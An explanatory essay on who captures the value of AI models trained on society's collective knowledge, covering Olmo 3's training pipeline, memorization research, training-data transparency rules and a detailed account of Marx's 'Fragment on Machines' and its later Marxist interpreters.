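# Who captures the value when society's collective knowledge is embodied in AI models

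## What does it mean to say that models embody collective knowledge?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, which lets it answer questions and write code from a description. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models and sell access to them. The models get their ability from an enormous amount of writing and code (and, for many models, images) that other people made, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. It includes forum answers, lecture notes, bug fixes and novels. Millions of people made this material, but a few companies own the most capable models. Who ends up with the benefits is a question for both economics and political philosophy, and it is older than computers. Karl Marx, who wrote of a "general intellect" in 1858, asked a similar question about factory machines.

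Writers on this subject often say that AI models "embody" society's collective knowledge. The phrase can have a fairly precise meaning, which is easier to understand with some knowledge of how developers make a model.

### From text to model

Commercial developers publish little about their methods. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes nearly everything, which makes its Olmo 3 a good worked example. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe each step in building a model with 32 billion *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine what the model does with any input. (Another word for them is parameters.)

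The team started with about 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of copied web pages. Filters removed spam, adult pages, pages of the wrong length and non-English pages. That left 38.8 billion documents, two thirds of which were exact copies of others. Removing those copies, then near-copies and boilerplate, left 9.7 billion documents, or about 36.5 terabytes of plain text.

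The team also added academic PDFs, code from GitHub (a site where programmers share software), math pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia, then sampled from the whole pool to get a training set of 5.9 trillion *tokens* (words or fragments of words). Ordinary web pages supply about three quarters of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and code about 7%. Wikipedia, probably the first example of collective knowledge most people would think of, supplies 0.04%.

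Olmo 3's training data is a selection from what people have put online in English, weighted toward whatever raises test scores. A classifier scored each web page for quality, and the team dropped low-scoring pages and repeated some high-scoring ones. They also increased the share of science and software because small trial models did better on tests with that mix. The data leaves out much of what a society knows, including most of what nobody wrote down.

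The next step is *pretraining*, which starts with random weights. The model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software then computes a penalty, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one in two gives a penalty of 1 bit, and one in a hundred gives about 6.6 bits. An algorithm then shifts every weight by a tiny amount in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and the process repeats with more text. Nobody types in facts or rules of grammar, but a model that has stored the fact that Lima is the capital of Peru will get a lower penalty on many sentences, so over trillions of tokens the adjustments favor weights that store such information.

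At this point the model can continue a web page but answers questions poorly. *Post-training* fixes that. For Olmo 3, it had three stages. The model first learned to imitate worked examples, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning, in which it attempted problems and software rewarded the attempts that passed a check. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes much the same sequence as standard across the field.

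Companies pay people to produce much of the material for these later stages by writing prompts and solutions and judging answers. Other models supply a growing part. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Arcee mixed prompts written by people with instructions generated by stronger models. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model for which other models had a significant role in supervising the training, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). The teacher models learned from human writing first, so people are still part of the chain, but it is longer and harder to follow.

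The picture from Olmo 3 broadly holds for the big commercial models too. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template, as a "common minimal baseline". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, which are the top brackets on the form. The sources include Common Crawl, GitHub, licensed and private datasets, Anthropic's own web crawler, chats from users who allow it, text that other models generated, and "acquired physical texts", presumably printed books.

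There is little more detail than that. Where the form asks for the most relevant web domains, Anthropic lists kinds of site (technical documentation, math sites) and mentions .com, .org and .net. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, which collects and grades these documents, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls. By December 2026 the lab had found 80 summaries and counted 46 models without one. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, it gave most large developers a C or C+ for transparency and lower grades for usefulness. The inputs clearly come from a vast number of people, but nobody outside the company can list them for any particular commercial model.

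### What the weights keep

A finished model is too small to contain its training text in the way a library contains books. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this limit by training small models on random strings of bits. These strings have no pattern to learn, so the models could predict them only from memory. Memorization rose with the amount of data until it reached a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per weight.

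Apply that to Olmo 3, and 32 billion weights could hold about 14 gigabytes, against 36.5 terabytes of web text in the pool. That is one byte for every 2,500 or so. (The largest model in the experiments had only 1.5 billion weights, so this is a rough extrapolation. Text also compresses well, though nowhere near 2,500-fold.)

When Morris and colleagues switched from random bits to real text, their models memorized specifics until they ran out of capacity, then began to replace them with patterns that work across many texts. A model that has learned to add, for example, can produce a sum it never saw. This shift is the best evidence that the knowledge in models is collective, because what survives compression is mostly what many texts have in common, and no single author can claim it.

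In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested whether 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download and run) had memorized passages from 200 books. At successive points in each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because even a model that gives every correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 right only about half a percent of the time.

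Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost entirely, including *1984*, and it reproduced nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book when given only the first few words. This evidence partly supports both sides in the copyright lawsuits, where authors tend to call models giant copying machines and companies tend to call them mere statistics. The extent of memorization depends on the book and the model.

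The first finding matters more to ordinary authors, whose blog posts are each one of billions. Morris and colleagues predict from their results that most modern models have trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average document was in the training set. Someone who wants to know whether their work was used to train a commercial model usually can't find out from the company's summary or from the model itself.

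Whether a model's weights contain knowledge depends on what the word requires, and philosophers disagree about that. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which is roughly a reliable ability to get things right, and reflective knowledge, which also requires understanding why one's beliefs are reliable. It attributes something like animal knowledge to models but denies that they have reflective knowledge or can reason. The denial of reasoning looks hard to maintain now that models produce new mathematics, as even the astronomer Williams, a severe critic of the industry, acknowledges in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026). But animal knowledge is enough for the question of who gets the money, because a machine that reliably drafts sound contracts is valuable to a law firm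 whether or not it understands why they are sound.

Saying that a model embodies collective knowledge means that it is a fixed set of numbers, derived largely from what a great many people wrote, that lets a machine do things that used to require a knowledgeable person.

### Who could gain

The people who created the training data contributed first. Some have licensing deals or a share in a legal settlement, but most have received only the chance to use the product.

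Workers whose jobs change can also be a source of the knowledge. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes how firms record the way experts handle hard cases and turn the recordings into software. It calls this the "codifier's curse" and treats it as a transfer of wealth from labor to capital. The experts face something like a prisoner's dilemma, where choices that make sense for each person leave all of them worse off. The paper models how such a transfer could work but does not measure how much has taken place. It suggests one way that unwritten knowledge can end up in an AI model's weights.

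Chip makers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors, and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out data centers that use them. Both get paid even if a particular model loses money. The *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable models, sell subscriptions and metered access, and their shareholders get any profit and any increase in the company's value. Users get a tool that may be worth far more to them than it costs. Governments collect taxes, buy AI for their own purposes, and write the rules on copyright, competition and employment that strongly affect how much everyone else gets.

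These groups overlap a good deal. Google designs chips, rents out computing and builds frontier models. A nurse who once answered questions on a health forum may be an author of the data, a worker whose job is changing, a daily user and, through her pension fund, a very small shareholder.

### Creating value and capturing it

Suppose a tool is worth 100 to its user, costs 10 to supply and sells for 30. The tool creates 90 of value, which is the benefit of 100 minus the cost of 10. The user keeps 70 and the seller keeps 20. Economists say that each party *captures* the value it keeps.

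If the price rises to 80, the tool still creates 90 in value, but the user keeps 20 and the seller 70. If a rival then offers an equally good tool at 12, the seller has to match that price, leaving the user with 88 and the seller with 2. Usefulness sets the total value, and competition, bargaining power and law largely determine how it is divided.

The people who helped make the tool useful don't appear in this arithmetic. If the tool is a model and a thousand authors wrote what it learned from, they have captured nothing as authors, however much they contributed. Suppose a court ordered the seller to pay them 5 per sale. With the price still at 30, the user would keep 70, the seller 15 and the authors 5. The seller's cost of 10 can also include somebody else's gain. If 6 of it goes to a chip maker whose chips cost 2 to produce, the chip maker has captured 4.

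*Profit* is what a seller has left after paying all its costs, including the cost of building the product. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing bill for Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model at $2.75 million, for about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs (the specialized chips that train models). At a margin of $20 a sale, the seller would need 137,500 sales to recover that bill before making any profit.

*Rent*, in economics, is income above what it takes to bring a resource into use, earned by controlling something scarce. If the seller would have built and supplied the tool for any price over 18, then 12 of the 30 is rent. A profit can contain a lot of rent or none. The difference matters for policy because a government could, in principle, tax away the rent and the tool would still exist.

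*Consumer surplus*, here 70, is the benefit users get beyond the price they pay. It does not appear in company accounts and is mostly absent from national income statistics.

*Labor share* is the percentage of output or income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. It can fall while pay rises. If a country's income grows from 100 to 150 and workers' pay grows from 60 to 75, workers have more money, but the labor share drops from 60% to 50%.

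Nearly everyone who has put words or code online has probably supplied some of the inputs to AI models, but few own the resulting models. The system card (a technical report) that Anthropic published for two of its models in June 2026 lists as their first ingredient "a proprietary mix of publicly available information from the internet". Anthropic owns the mix and the models, although the information was open to all.

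Cost is part of the reason ownership is narrow. A nonprofit could afford Olmo 3, but Axios reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, about a hundred times as many as Olmo 3 used. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is not a modification of an earlier one, so a company can have to spend a similar amount again on a new generation. Olmo 3 and other open-weight models show that narrow ownership is not inevitable, and it is much more typical of the frontier than of the field as a whole.

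By Williams's rough figures, the heads of the AI companies hope for revenues in the trillions of dollars, while the money going to the people whose work trained the models is in the low billions, most of it from a settlement of about $1.5 billion between Anthropic and book authors. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets hopes against actual payments, and it uses revenue, a large part of which goes to chip makers and cloud companies. It also leaves out the consumer surplus that the same millions of people receive when they use the models. But a user who wrote nothing gets that surplus on the same terms as one who wrote a textbook, and neither gains any say over the model or any stake in its earnings.

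## What did Marx say about knowledge built into machines?

Marx wrote most directly about knowledge and machines in the *Fragment on Machines*, about twenty printed pages of the *Grundrisse*, seven notebooks he filled in the winter of 1857–58. He argues there that the owners of machinery take over knowledge that society as a whole produced, and that in doing so they undermine the system that makes them rich. He meant the notes only for himself, and they are rough and leave most of their terms unexplained.

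### Marx's vocabulary

In Marx's theory, the *value* of a product is the labor time it takes to make. A table that takes ten hours has twice the value of a chair that takes five and, as a first approximation, sells for twice as much. Economists who talk about creating and capturing value mean something else, which depends on what a product is worth to its user. Marx calls usefulness *use value* and keeps it separate.

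Suppose someone works an eight-hour day and produces value equal to the day's wage in the first four hours. Marx calls those four hours *necessary labor* and the other four *surplus labor*. The employer keeps the value added during surplus labor, which Marx calls *surplus value*.

*Living labor* is work someone is doing now. *Objectified labor* is past work stored in a thing, such as a loom. The loom is also *fixed capital*, meaning the machines, buildings and other durable equipment a firm owns.

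Marx says a machine adds value only by passing on the labor that went into building it and by making workers more productive, so that they cover their wages in fewer hours and spend more of the day on surplus labor. He was arguing against the Earl of Lauderdale, a Scottish economist who held that machinery is a source of value in its own right. Marx borrowed his reply from the English socialist Thomas Hodgskin, who argued that a road can't share in its user's gains, so any payment for it goes to a person, such as its builder.

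### How skill moves into the machine

How well a hand tool works depends on the skill of the person using it. In a mechanized factory, Marx writes, the machine "is itself the virtuoso", and the worker feeds it, watches it and guards against stoppages. The science that makes the machine work "does not exist in the worker's consciousness", and the worker experiences it only through what the machine does.

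Marx's main conclusion about ownership is that once capital absorbs society's knowledge and skill, which he calls "the general productive forces of the social brain", they appear to be properties of capital. The knowledge came from a great many people, but it is now built into equipment that a firm owns, so the equipment seems to produce the output by itself. The firm also didn't pay for most of this knowledge. Marx says that as science advances and machinery gets more productive, capital takes this general progress "free of charge". A mill owner pays for a steam engine, including the labor of the people who built it, but not for the centuries of work in mechanics that made it possible.

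Marx describes two ways in which knowledge gets into a machine. Firms can apply science directly, by working out the physical and chemical laws that let a machine do what a worker did. "Invention then becomes a business", he writes, but only once industry is already well developed. More often, employers divide a job into simpler and simpler operations until a mechanism can perform each one. The owner then has the worker's way of working in the form of a machine, and the worker's skill sells for less. Marx thought this was why workers fought machinery. A weaver whose skill is built into a loom loses something he used to sell, whereas a firm that uses Newton's laws doesn't take them from anyone.

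Marx objected to the ownership of machines, not to machines themselves. A machine would still be useful if it stopped being capital, just as gold would still be useful if it stopped being money. He writes that a hand tool makes the worker independent and machinery makes him dependent, but that machinery has this effect only while it is somebody's fixed capital and the worker is there for a wage.

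### Why the gains shrink

Earlier in the *Grundrisse*, Marx calculates how much an owner gains when workers become more productive. He uses fractions of a day, which are converted to hours here. The eight-hour day starts with four hours of necessary labor. If productivity doubles and the wage still buys the same goods, workers produce the equivalent of their wages in two hours, which leaves six hours of surplus labor. A second doubling leaves seven hours, and a third leaves seven and a half.

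| Productivity | Necessary labor (hours) | Surplus labor (hours) | Surplus hours gained | Owner's share in goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 4 | 4 | – | 4 |
| 2 times | 2 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 times | 1 | 7 | 1 | 28 |
| 8 times | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 60 |

(The last column is not in Marx. It counts as one unit whatever an hour of work produced at the start.)

In general, if necessary labor takes *N* hours and productivity rises *k* times, the owner gains *N* − *N*/*k* hours. The surplus approaches eight hours but never reaches it, because workers always need some part of the day to produce their own living. Marx also tries an extreme case in which necessary labor is already a thousandth of the day, or about 29 seconds out of eight hours. A thousandfold rise in productivity would then gain the owner slightly less than 29 seconds. (Marx miscalculated this gain as about an eleventh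 of a day.) He concludes that the more developed capital already is, "the more terribly must it develop the productive force" to get a smaller and smaller addition to the surplus.

He adds that this holds "only in this abstraction" and that other factors would change it significantly. The result also depends on the wage assumption. If wages bought twice as many goods every time productivity doubled, necessary labor would stay at four hours and the owner would gain no surplus hours.

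The shrinking also depends on counting in hours. Counted in goods, the owner gains 8 units from the first doubling, 16 from the second and 32 from the third, while the worker still gets 4. Marx knew that the owner ends up with more goods, but he disregarded this because his theory measures capital's gains in labor time. Few economists outside the Marxist tradition accept that measure, and without it the example describes an owner whose gains grow with each doubling. By either measure, if pay keeps buying the same goods while productivity rises eightfold, the workers' share of the output falls from a half to a sixteenth.

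### The "moving contradiction"

People in the example still work the full day, but in the Fragment, Marx imagines production in which the worker "steps to the side" and becomes a "watchman and regulator". Output then depends mostly on the state of science and on how well people combine their efforts, and hardly at all on hours worked, so counting hours becomes a poor way to measure wealth.

Firms can't stop counting them, though, because in Marx's theory their profit comes from surplus labor time. He therefore calls capital "the moving contradiction". It drives labor time down to a minimum and yet keeps labor time "as sole measure and source of wealth". (Marx often writes about capital as if it had wishes. He means a pressure that acts on all owners, whatever any one of them wants.)

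Marx expects this system to break down. Better machines free up time, but owners turn it into more surplus labor, so people with the most advanced machinery work longer than people once did with the crudest tools. When this goes too far, firms produce more than they can sell at a profit, and work stops. As the problem grows, he argues, it becomes evident that "the mass of workers must themselves appropriate their own surplus labour", and production based on exchange value (production for sale) breaks down.

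Marx expects that society would afterwards use the machines to cut necessary work for everyone, and would measure its wealth in free time. He quotes an English pamphlet of 1821, which held that a nation is truly wealthy when people work six hours a day instead of twelve. People would use their free time for rest, art and science, and would come back to work more capable. Marx says that from the point of view of production, free time could count as making fixed capital, "this fixed capital being man himself". He did not share the French utopian Charles Fourier's hope that work would turn into play.

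The weakest step is the one from breakdown to a takeover by the workers. Spence (2019) points out in *Marx against Marx* that the Fragment contains no union, party or political campaign, and that the change follows from the logic of fixed capital. Spence also notes that Marx explained the actual crisis of 1857–58 quite differently in newspaper articles he was writing at the time, through trade, money and debt, and concludes that the Fragment was a private thought experiment. That seems right, and it is a reason not to treat these pages as Marx's settled forecast. The account of machinery that Marx published in *Capital* nine years later has no such breakdown, and Heinrich (2013) argues in *The 'Fragment on Machines'* that in 1858 Marx had not yet worked out some of the concepts he needed.

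### The sentence about the general intellect

The phrase "general intellect" occurs once, shortly after the passage on the moving contradiction. Marx calls locomotives, railways, telegraphs and automatic spinning machines "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand". He then writes that the growth of fixed capital is a sign of how far "general social knowledge" has become "a direct force of production", and therefore also of how far the way people live together is "under the control of the general intellect" and has changed to suit it.

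Marx claims in this sentence that a society's machinery indicates how much of its knowledge is being used in production, and that this knowledge also reshapes life outside the factory, as railways and telegraphs had done by 1858. He does not say that the general intellect is a mind, or that it is new. On Spence's reading, every society has its own general knowledge, and the new factor is fixed capital, which applies that knowledge on a scale that earlier tools could not.

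"Under the control of" is harder to interpret. It suggests that society has used its knowledge to take charge of its own affairs. But about a dozen pages earlier, Marx says the same knowledge confronts the worker as "an alien power". Perhaps he meant that machinery makes such control possible but private ownership hinders it. That would fit the rest of the passage, but he does not say so.

### Thompson, Babbage and the machinery debate

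Marx wrote in German but put "general intellect" in English, which suggests that he had picked it up from English writers. Pasquinelli (2019), in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, traces it to the Machinery Question, the British debate of the 1820s and 1830s over machines that replaced workers. Some reformers saw education as a response to unemployment. They founded Mechanics' Institutes, where workers could study science, and campaigned for the "March of Intellect". *The London Magazine* wrote in 1828 that "the general intellect of the country" had greatly progressed.

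Pasquinelli's main candidate for the source of Marx's phrase "general intellect" is the socialist William Thompson, whose *Inquiry into the Principles of the Distribution of Wealth* came out in 1824. Thompson used the phrase when he complained that society stunts its general intellect by keeping from women the knowledge that men have. He also wrote that knowledge starts out as part of a worker's skill, but as scholars and laborers grow apart it becomes "an instrument, capable of being detached from labour and opposed to it". He thought factories kept workers ignorant of how their machines ran so that others could take what they produced. Yet he was hopeful about knowledge because, unlike the limited supply of goods, it multiplies as it spreads, and he put much of his trust in education and equal rights.

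Marx does not name Thompson in the Fragment, but Thompson is a likely source. Thompson's book has both the phrase and the idea, and Marx quoted its lines about detached knowledge in *Capital*, in a footnote to a passage on the same subject. The phrase was common enough in the press, though, that Marx could have met it elsewhere.

The influence of Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, is easier to document. Notes to the *Grundrisse* show that Marx cited his work in the same notebook. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), Babbage explained how a machine can grow out of divided work. A man who does nothing but cut metal on a lathe will notice that one angle gives the cleanest cut. He fixes the tool at that angle, then adds a screw to move it along slowly, and he has invented the sliding rest. Once every step of a job has its own simple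 tool, joining the tools and driving them from one source of power makes a machine. Marx copied out this definition in his *Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63* and judged it right "in one sense", stressing that the simple tools also came from the division of labor.

Babbage also argued that dividing work saves on wages, because the manufacturer can pay for exactly as much skill as each step requires. In his figures for English pin making, the man who whitened the pins earned six shillings a day, while the women who fixed the heads on earned one shilling and threepence. Fixing heads took more than half the total time, and the three best-paid operations took about a seventeenth of it. A single person making whole pins would need the six-shilling skill but would spend most of the day on work worth far less. Employers therefore had a reason to divide work well before any machine was available, and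 dividing it made it easier to mechanize.

Marx took a related point from Hodgskin, who helped found the London Mechanics' Institute. Hodgskin wrote that when each person makes only part of something, "there is nothing on which the labourer can seize" and call his own product. Marx quotes the line in the Fragment, then treats the combined activity of society as the real producer.

### From notebook to book

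Marx put the notebooks aside in May 1858 and hardly used them again after his next book. According to Musto's *Dissemination and Reception of the Grundrisse in the World*, probably not even Friedrich Engels, his closest collaborator, ever read them. David Ryazanov, who ran the Marx-Engels Institute in Moscow, announced their existence in 1923. The institute's successor published them in German in 1939, under a title chosen by the editor Pavel Veller, and added an appendix in 1941. It printed three thousand copies, few of which left the Soviet Union. An East Berlin edition of thirty thousand followed in 1953, and Martin Nicolaus's complete English translation came out in 1973.

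Marx's passage on machines got its title, "Frammento sulle macchine" ("Fragment on Machines"), when the Italian Marxist journal *Quaderni Rossi* published Renato Solmi's translation in 1964. Spence credits Solmi with the title, while Pasquinelli credits the journal's editor, Raniero Panzieri. Spence thinks the title is a poor choice because Marx was writing less about individual machines than about the "automatic system of machinery" that was replacing them.

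## Which parts of Marx's argument did later Marxists keep, and which did they reject?

The Italian Marxists who published the Fragment in 1964 belonged to a movement called *operaismo*, or workerism, which explained changes in industry as responses to workers' resistance. Writers from that movement made the Fragment famous and changed one of its main claims. Marx had located society's knowledge in machinery, and they argued that it also exists in anyone who talks, learns and works with others. Other Marxists replied that this reading relies on pages Marx had outgrown by the time he published *Capital* in 1867. Much of the dispute is about Marx's labor theory of value, though some claims on both sides don't depend on it.

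### Knowledge in living people

Antonio Negri, the best known of the Italian writers, published *Marx Beyond Marx* in 1979. He thought the Fragment might be the finest piece of dialectical reasoning in Marx's work, and he wanted people to read the *Grundrisse* for itself, not as a rough draft of *Capital*. He saw all of society as a "social factory", in which people who never enter a plant still help to produce what firms sell. He therefore also thought that many more people might resist.

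Virno's *General intellect* (2001) states the change to Marx most clearly. Virno criticizes Marx for identifying the general intellect entirely with fixed capital and missing the part that exists as living labor. Fiat's plant at Melfi, in southern Italy, depends on workers talking to each other and adjusting as they go, an ability no machine contains. Virno calls the people who have this ability *mass intellectuality*. The term covers nearly everybody, not only graduates, because he means language, memory and the capacity to learn. His model is a speaker, who uses a language that belongs to nobody to say something new.

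Virno keeps Marx's forecast that knowledge would overtake hours of work as the main source of output, and thinks it came true under *post-Fordism*, the flexible production that followed the mass assembly line. He rejects Marx's forecast that capitalism would then break down. Machines freed up time, but people got it as layoffs, early retirement and long-term unemployment, and employers now profit from what their workers learn outside working hours. Virno also thinks bosses gained more personal power over workers. A worker with a fixed task can point to the rules of the job, but a worker hired for a general ability to think and talk depends much more on what a particular manager wants.

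Lazzarato's *Immaterial Labor* (1996) defines immaterial labor as work that produces the informational and cultural content of a product. It includes the computer skills that ordinary jobs now require and activities that people don't usually count as work, such as setting fashions and shaping public opinion. In advertising, software or photography, much of this work happens outside any firm, in what Lazzarato calls a "basin of immaterial labor". Small teams, often of one person, form for a project and then disperse until somebody needs them again. He concludes that industry takes over a workforce it didn't create, made up of people who already know how to organize their own work. He doesn't find this liberating, because the self-employed people he describes have little security and can hardly tell leisure from work.

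*From Formal Subsumption to General Intellect* (Vercellone, 2007) traces how control of knowledge shifted between workers and owners. From the sixteenth century to the end of the eighteenth, merchants handed out work to artisans at home. The artisans had the knowledge, so the merchants controlled them mainly through money and trade, which Marx calls *formal subsumption*. After the Industrial Revolution, owners built the knowledge into machines and the organization of the factory, and workers came to depend on them for technique as well as wages (*real subsumption*). Vercellone thinks this began to reverse in the late 1960s. Mass schooling, which workers had fought for and the welfare state paid for, gave wage earners knowledge that was not built into machines, and many refused to keep working on the assembly line. He calls the result *cognitive capitalism*.

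### From profit to rent

In Vercellone's account, a factory owner could say that he earned his profit by organizing production, since he brought together the machines, methods and people. If people now arrive with knowledge they acquired in schools, families and networks of friends, and can coordinate their own work, the firm contributes less, but it can still make money by controlling access to something, as a landlord does. Vercellone points to intellectual property, which makes knowledge scarce when sharing it would cost next to nothing, and to the return of commercial and financial ways of making money that recall the merchants of the sixteenth century. In later work he described this as profit becoming rent, a conclusion that some present-day writers on technology companies reach through different arguments.

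The argument works best for something like a patent on a method that researchers developed with public money, where the owner adds little beyond the right to exclude others. It is less convincing when a firm spends heavily to turn free knowledge into something people can use, because part of its income then pays for that spending. Estimating how much of the rest is rent would require looking at the firm's costs.

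In a chapter of *In Marx's Laboratory* (Bellofiore, Starosta and Thomas, 2013), the philosopher Tony Smith agrees with Virno and Vercellone that widely shared knowledge matters more than it used to, but he thinks they underrate how much it mattered in the past. Marx describes in *Capital* how engineers improved machines using what workers had learned from running them. Vercellone himself admits that a Fordist assembly line would have stopped if workers had done only what their instructions prescribed. Smith also thinks they exaggerate how free workers are now, because information technology controls some workers much as the power loom controlled weavers. Call-center staff in poorer countries read prewritten answers off a screen while software times them. Employees who process credit requests at American Express use an expert system that approves or refuses the loan and sets the interest rate.

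The Italians' claim could be defended as describing a trend rather than the typical job. But Virno goes further and writes that the tendency Marx described has been realized, and Smith's cases count against that. Both sides argue mostly from examples, so it is hard to say how many jobs fit either description.

### What Marx dropped

Heinrich objects to every step of the Fragment's argument, from the disappearance of direct labor to the collapse of production for exchange. He argues that the problems arise because Marx had not yet worked out the distinction between *concrete labor* and *abstract labor*. Concrete labor is a particular activity, such as weaving, that makes a particular useful thing. Abstract labor is the same work counted only as a portion of society's total labor, at average productivity, which makes cloth comparable with coal in exchange.

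A firm buys a machine only if it saves more in wages than it adds in cost, which limits how far machines displace labor. Suppose a machine costs 50,000 and wears out after making 10,000 pieces, so that it adds 5 to the cost of each. If it saves an hour of work per piece, the firm will buy it when the hourly wage is 6 but keep the worker when the wage is 4, even though the machine would make labor more productive.

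The claim that labor stops being the main source of wealth depends on what wealth means. If it means useful things, Heinrich says, direct labor was never the main source, because fertile soil and earlier inventions matter just as much. If it means value in Marx's sense, labor remains the source, because the labor that went into building the machine counts too. Value was always measured by the social average of labor time rather than the hours of the particular worker at the last stage, and it can still be measured that way when those hours shrink. Marx also gives no reason why difficulty in measuring value would bring production to a halt.

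Marx was impatient for a revolution when he wrote this, which probably explains why he accepted such a weak argument. He expected the crisis of 1857 to bring one, but it passed quickly and capitalism came out of it stronger. Twenty years later he told his Russian translator, Nikolai Danielson, that he couldn't finish *Capital* until the current crisis had reached its height, because he still had things to learn from it. According to Heinrich's *“Capital” after MEGA* (2016), he was by then also questioning his earlier results on crises and the falling rate of profit.

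Spence adds detail to the contrast with *Capital*, whose machinery chapter covers named industries, mostly English ones. There Marx describes women and children entering the mills, skilled men losing their jobs, and what workers won through the Factory Acts. The Fragment discusses machinery without tying it to an industry or considering whether its products can be sold. Spence also gives the phrase "direct force of production" less weight than the Italians do, because in 1858 Marx used "productive force" loosely, for anything from science to the intensity of work. Since Spence holds that the Fragment is about fixed capital and that every society has a general intellect, he concludes that the Fragment has little to contribute to theories of cognitive capitalism.

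This is a persuasive reading of Marx but a weaker objection to Virno, who says openly that he is correcting Marx. Virno's claim about modern work could be true even if Marx meant something else. Every society could also have general knowledge while some depend on it far more than others, and Marx's sentence does refer to the "degree" to which knowledge has become a force of production.

Guido Starosta, in the same collection as Smith, defends the Fragment for another reason. He thinks *Capital* leaves a gap between the chapters on machinery and the revolution Marx predicts at the end of the first volume. To run production for themselves, workers would need a general scientific understanding of it, and Marx doesn't fully explain how factory life would give them one. Starosta finds part of the missing explanation in the Fragment, so he treats the two texts as complementary.

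Heinrich is more convincing about collapse, but his criticism leaves Marx's account of how knowledge gets into machinery largely intact. In the passages Heinrich quotes from *Capital*, Marx still writes that the machine operator's skill shrinks to almost nothing beside the science built into the system, and that this science serves the owner, but he no longer thinks it threatens the owner's position.

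### Why firms keep mechanizing

In *Capital*, Marx reduces the Fragment's "moving contradiction" to a riddle he takes from the eighteenth-century French economist François Quesnay. Why do producers who care only about exchange value keep lowering the exchange value of what they sell? He answers with *relative surplus value*, the extra surplus that owners get when workers need less of the day to cover their wages.

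For example, leave materials aside and suppose that an hour of work adds 10 in value, of which the worker gets 5 as wages. A good takes one hour to make and sells at 10. Then one firm finds a way to make it in half an hour, so each of its units contains only 5 in labor value. Its rivals still need an hour, so the going price is still 10. The firm has twice as many units to sell and cuts its price to 9 to attract buyers. It still makes an extra 4 on each unit.

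| | Hours per unit | Price | Wages per unit | Surplus per unit | Surplus per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First firm with the new method | 0.5 | 9 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 13 |
| Rivals that match its price | 1 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Every firm with the new method | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The rivals' surplus has dropped from 5 to 4 an hour, and the first firm could easily cut its price again. The rivals adopt the new method to survive. Competition then pushes the price down to 5, the first firm's extra gain disappears, and every firm again makes a surplus of 5 an hour.

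Owners get a lasting gain only if the good is something workers buy. If everything workers buy halves in price, 2.5 an hour buys what 5 used to, so wages can fall to 2.5, leaving owners 7.5 out of every 10. No single firm intended this. An extract on Oxford University Press's blog (2017) points out that workers may also end up better off if they win part of the benefit. At a wage of 3, they could buy a fifth more than before, while owners would still get 7 instead of 5.

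On this account, rising productivity doesn't lead toward a breakdown, because a firm seeks the surplus in each product, not the product's total value. The account depends on rivals being able to copy the new method. If a patent, a secret or a very high initial cost stops them, the price can stay near 9 and the first firm can keep collecting its extra 4. That extra is a rent, so a follower of *Capital* and a follower of Vercellone could agree about such a firm even if they disagreed about most other things.

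### Does labor time still measure value?

Virno and Vercellone think that the hours spent making a product no longer measure its value, because output now depends on abilities that people develop over a lifetime, mostly away from work.

Smith replies that Virno and Vercellone confuse value with wealth. Firms have always relied on what Marx calls "free gifts", including fertile soil, wind and water power, science, and the unpaid care that mostly women give. If labor time had to account for everything that makes a society rich, Marx's theory of value would already have failed in his own day. Smith takes the theory to be about how people who produce separately, for private gain, are connected to each other. A firm makes something on its own initiative and finds out whether society wanted that work only when somebody pays for the result. That is still true of firms that depend on knowledge. Smith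 concedes that some sentences in the Fragment support their reading, but attributes them to Marx's own failure to distinguish value from wealth.

In *The Fragment on Machines* (2018), the sociologist Frederick Harry Pitts similarly argues that Negri and his co-author Michael Hardt concentrate on changes in what people do at work and overlook how little has changed in the form that work takes in exchange. Nobody can time the thinking a designer does at home, but her employer still has to sell the design, and other firms' designs still limit the price.

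Smith's defense saves the theory by weakening its claims. He holds that money is the only socially objective measure of value. If so, nobody can independently check hours of labor against prices, and the theory describes how a market society holds together but doesn't predict prices. Virno and Vercellone were attacking the stronger idea that the labor in a product determines its value. They could be right to reject that idea even if Smith is right about his weaker version.

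### Can a machine create value?

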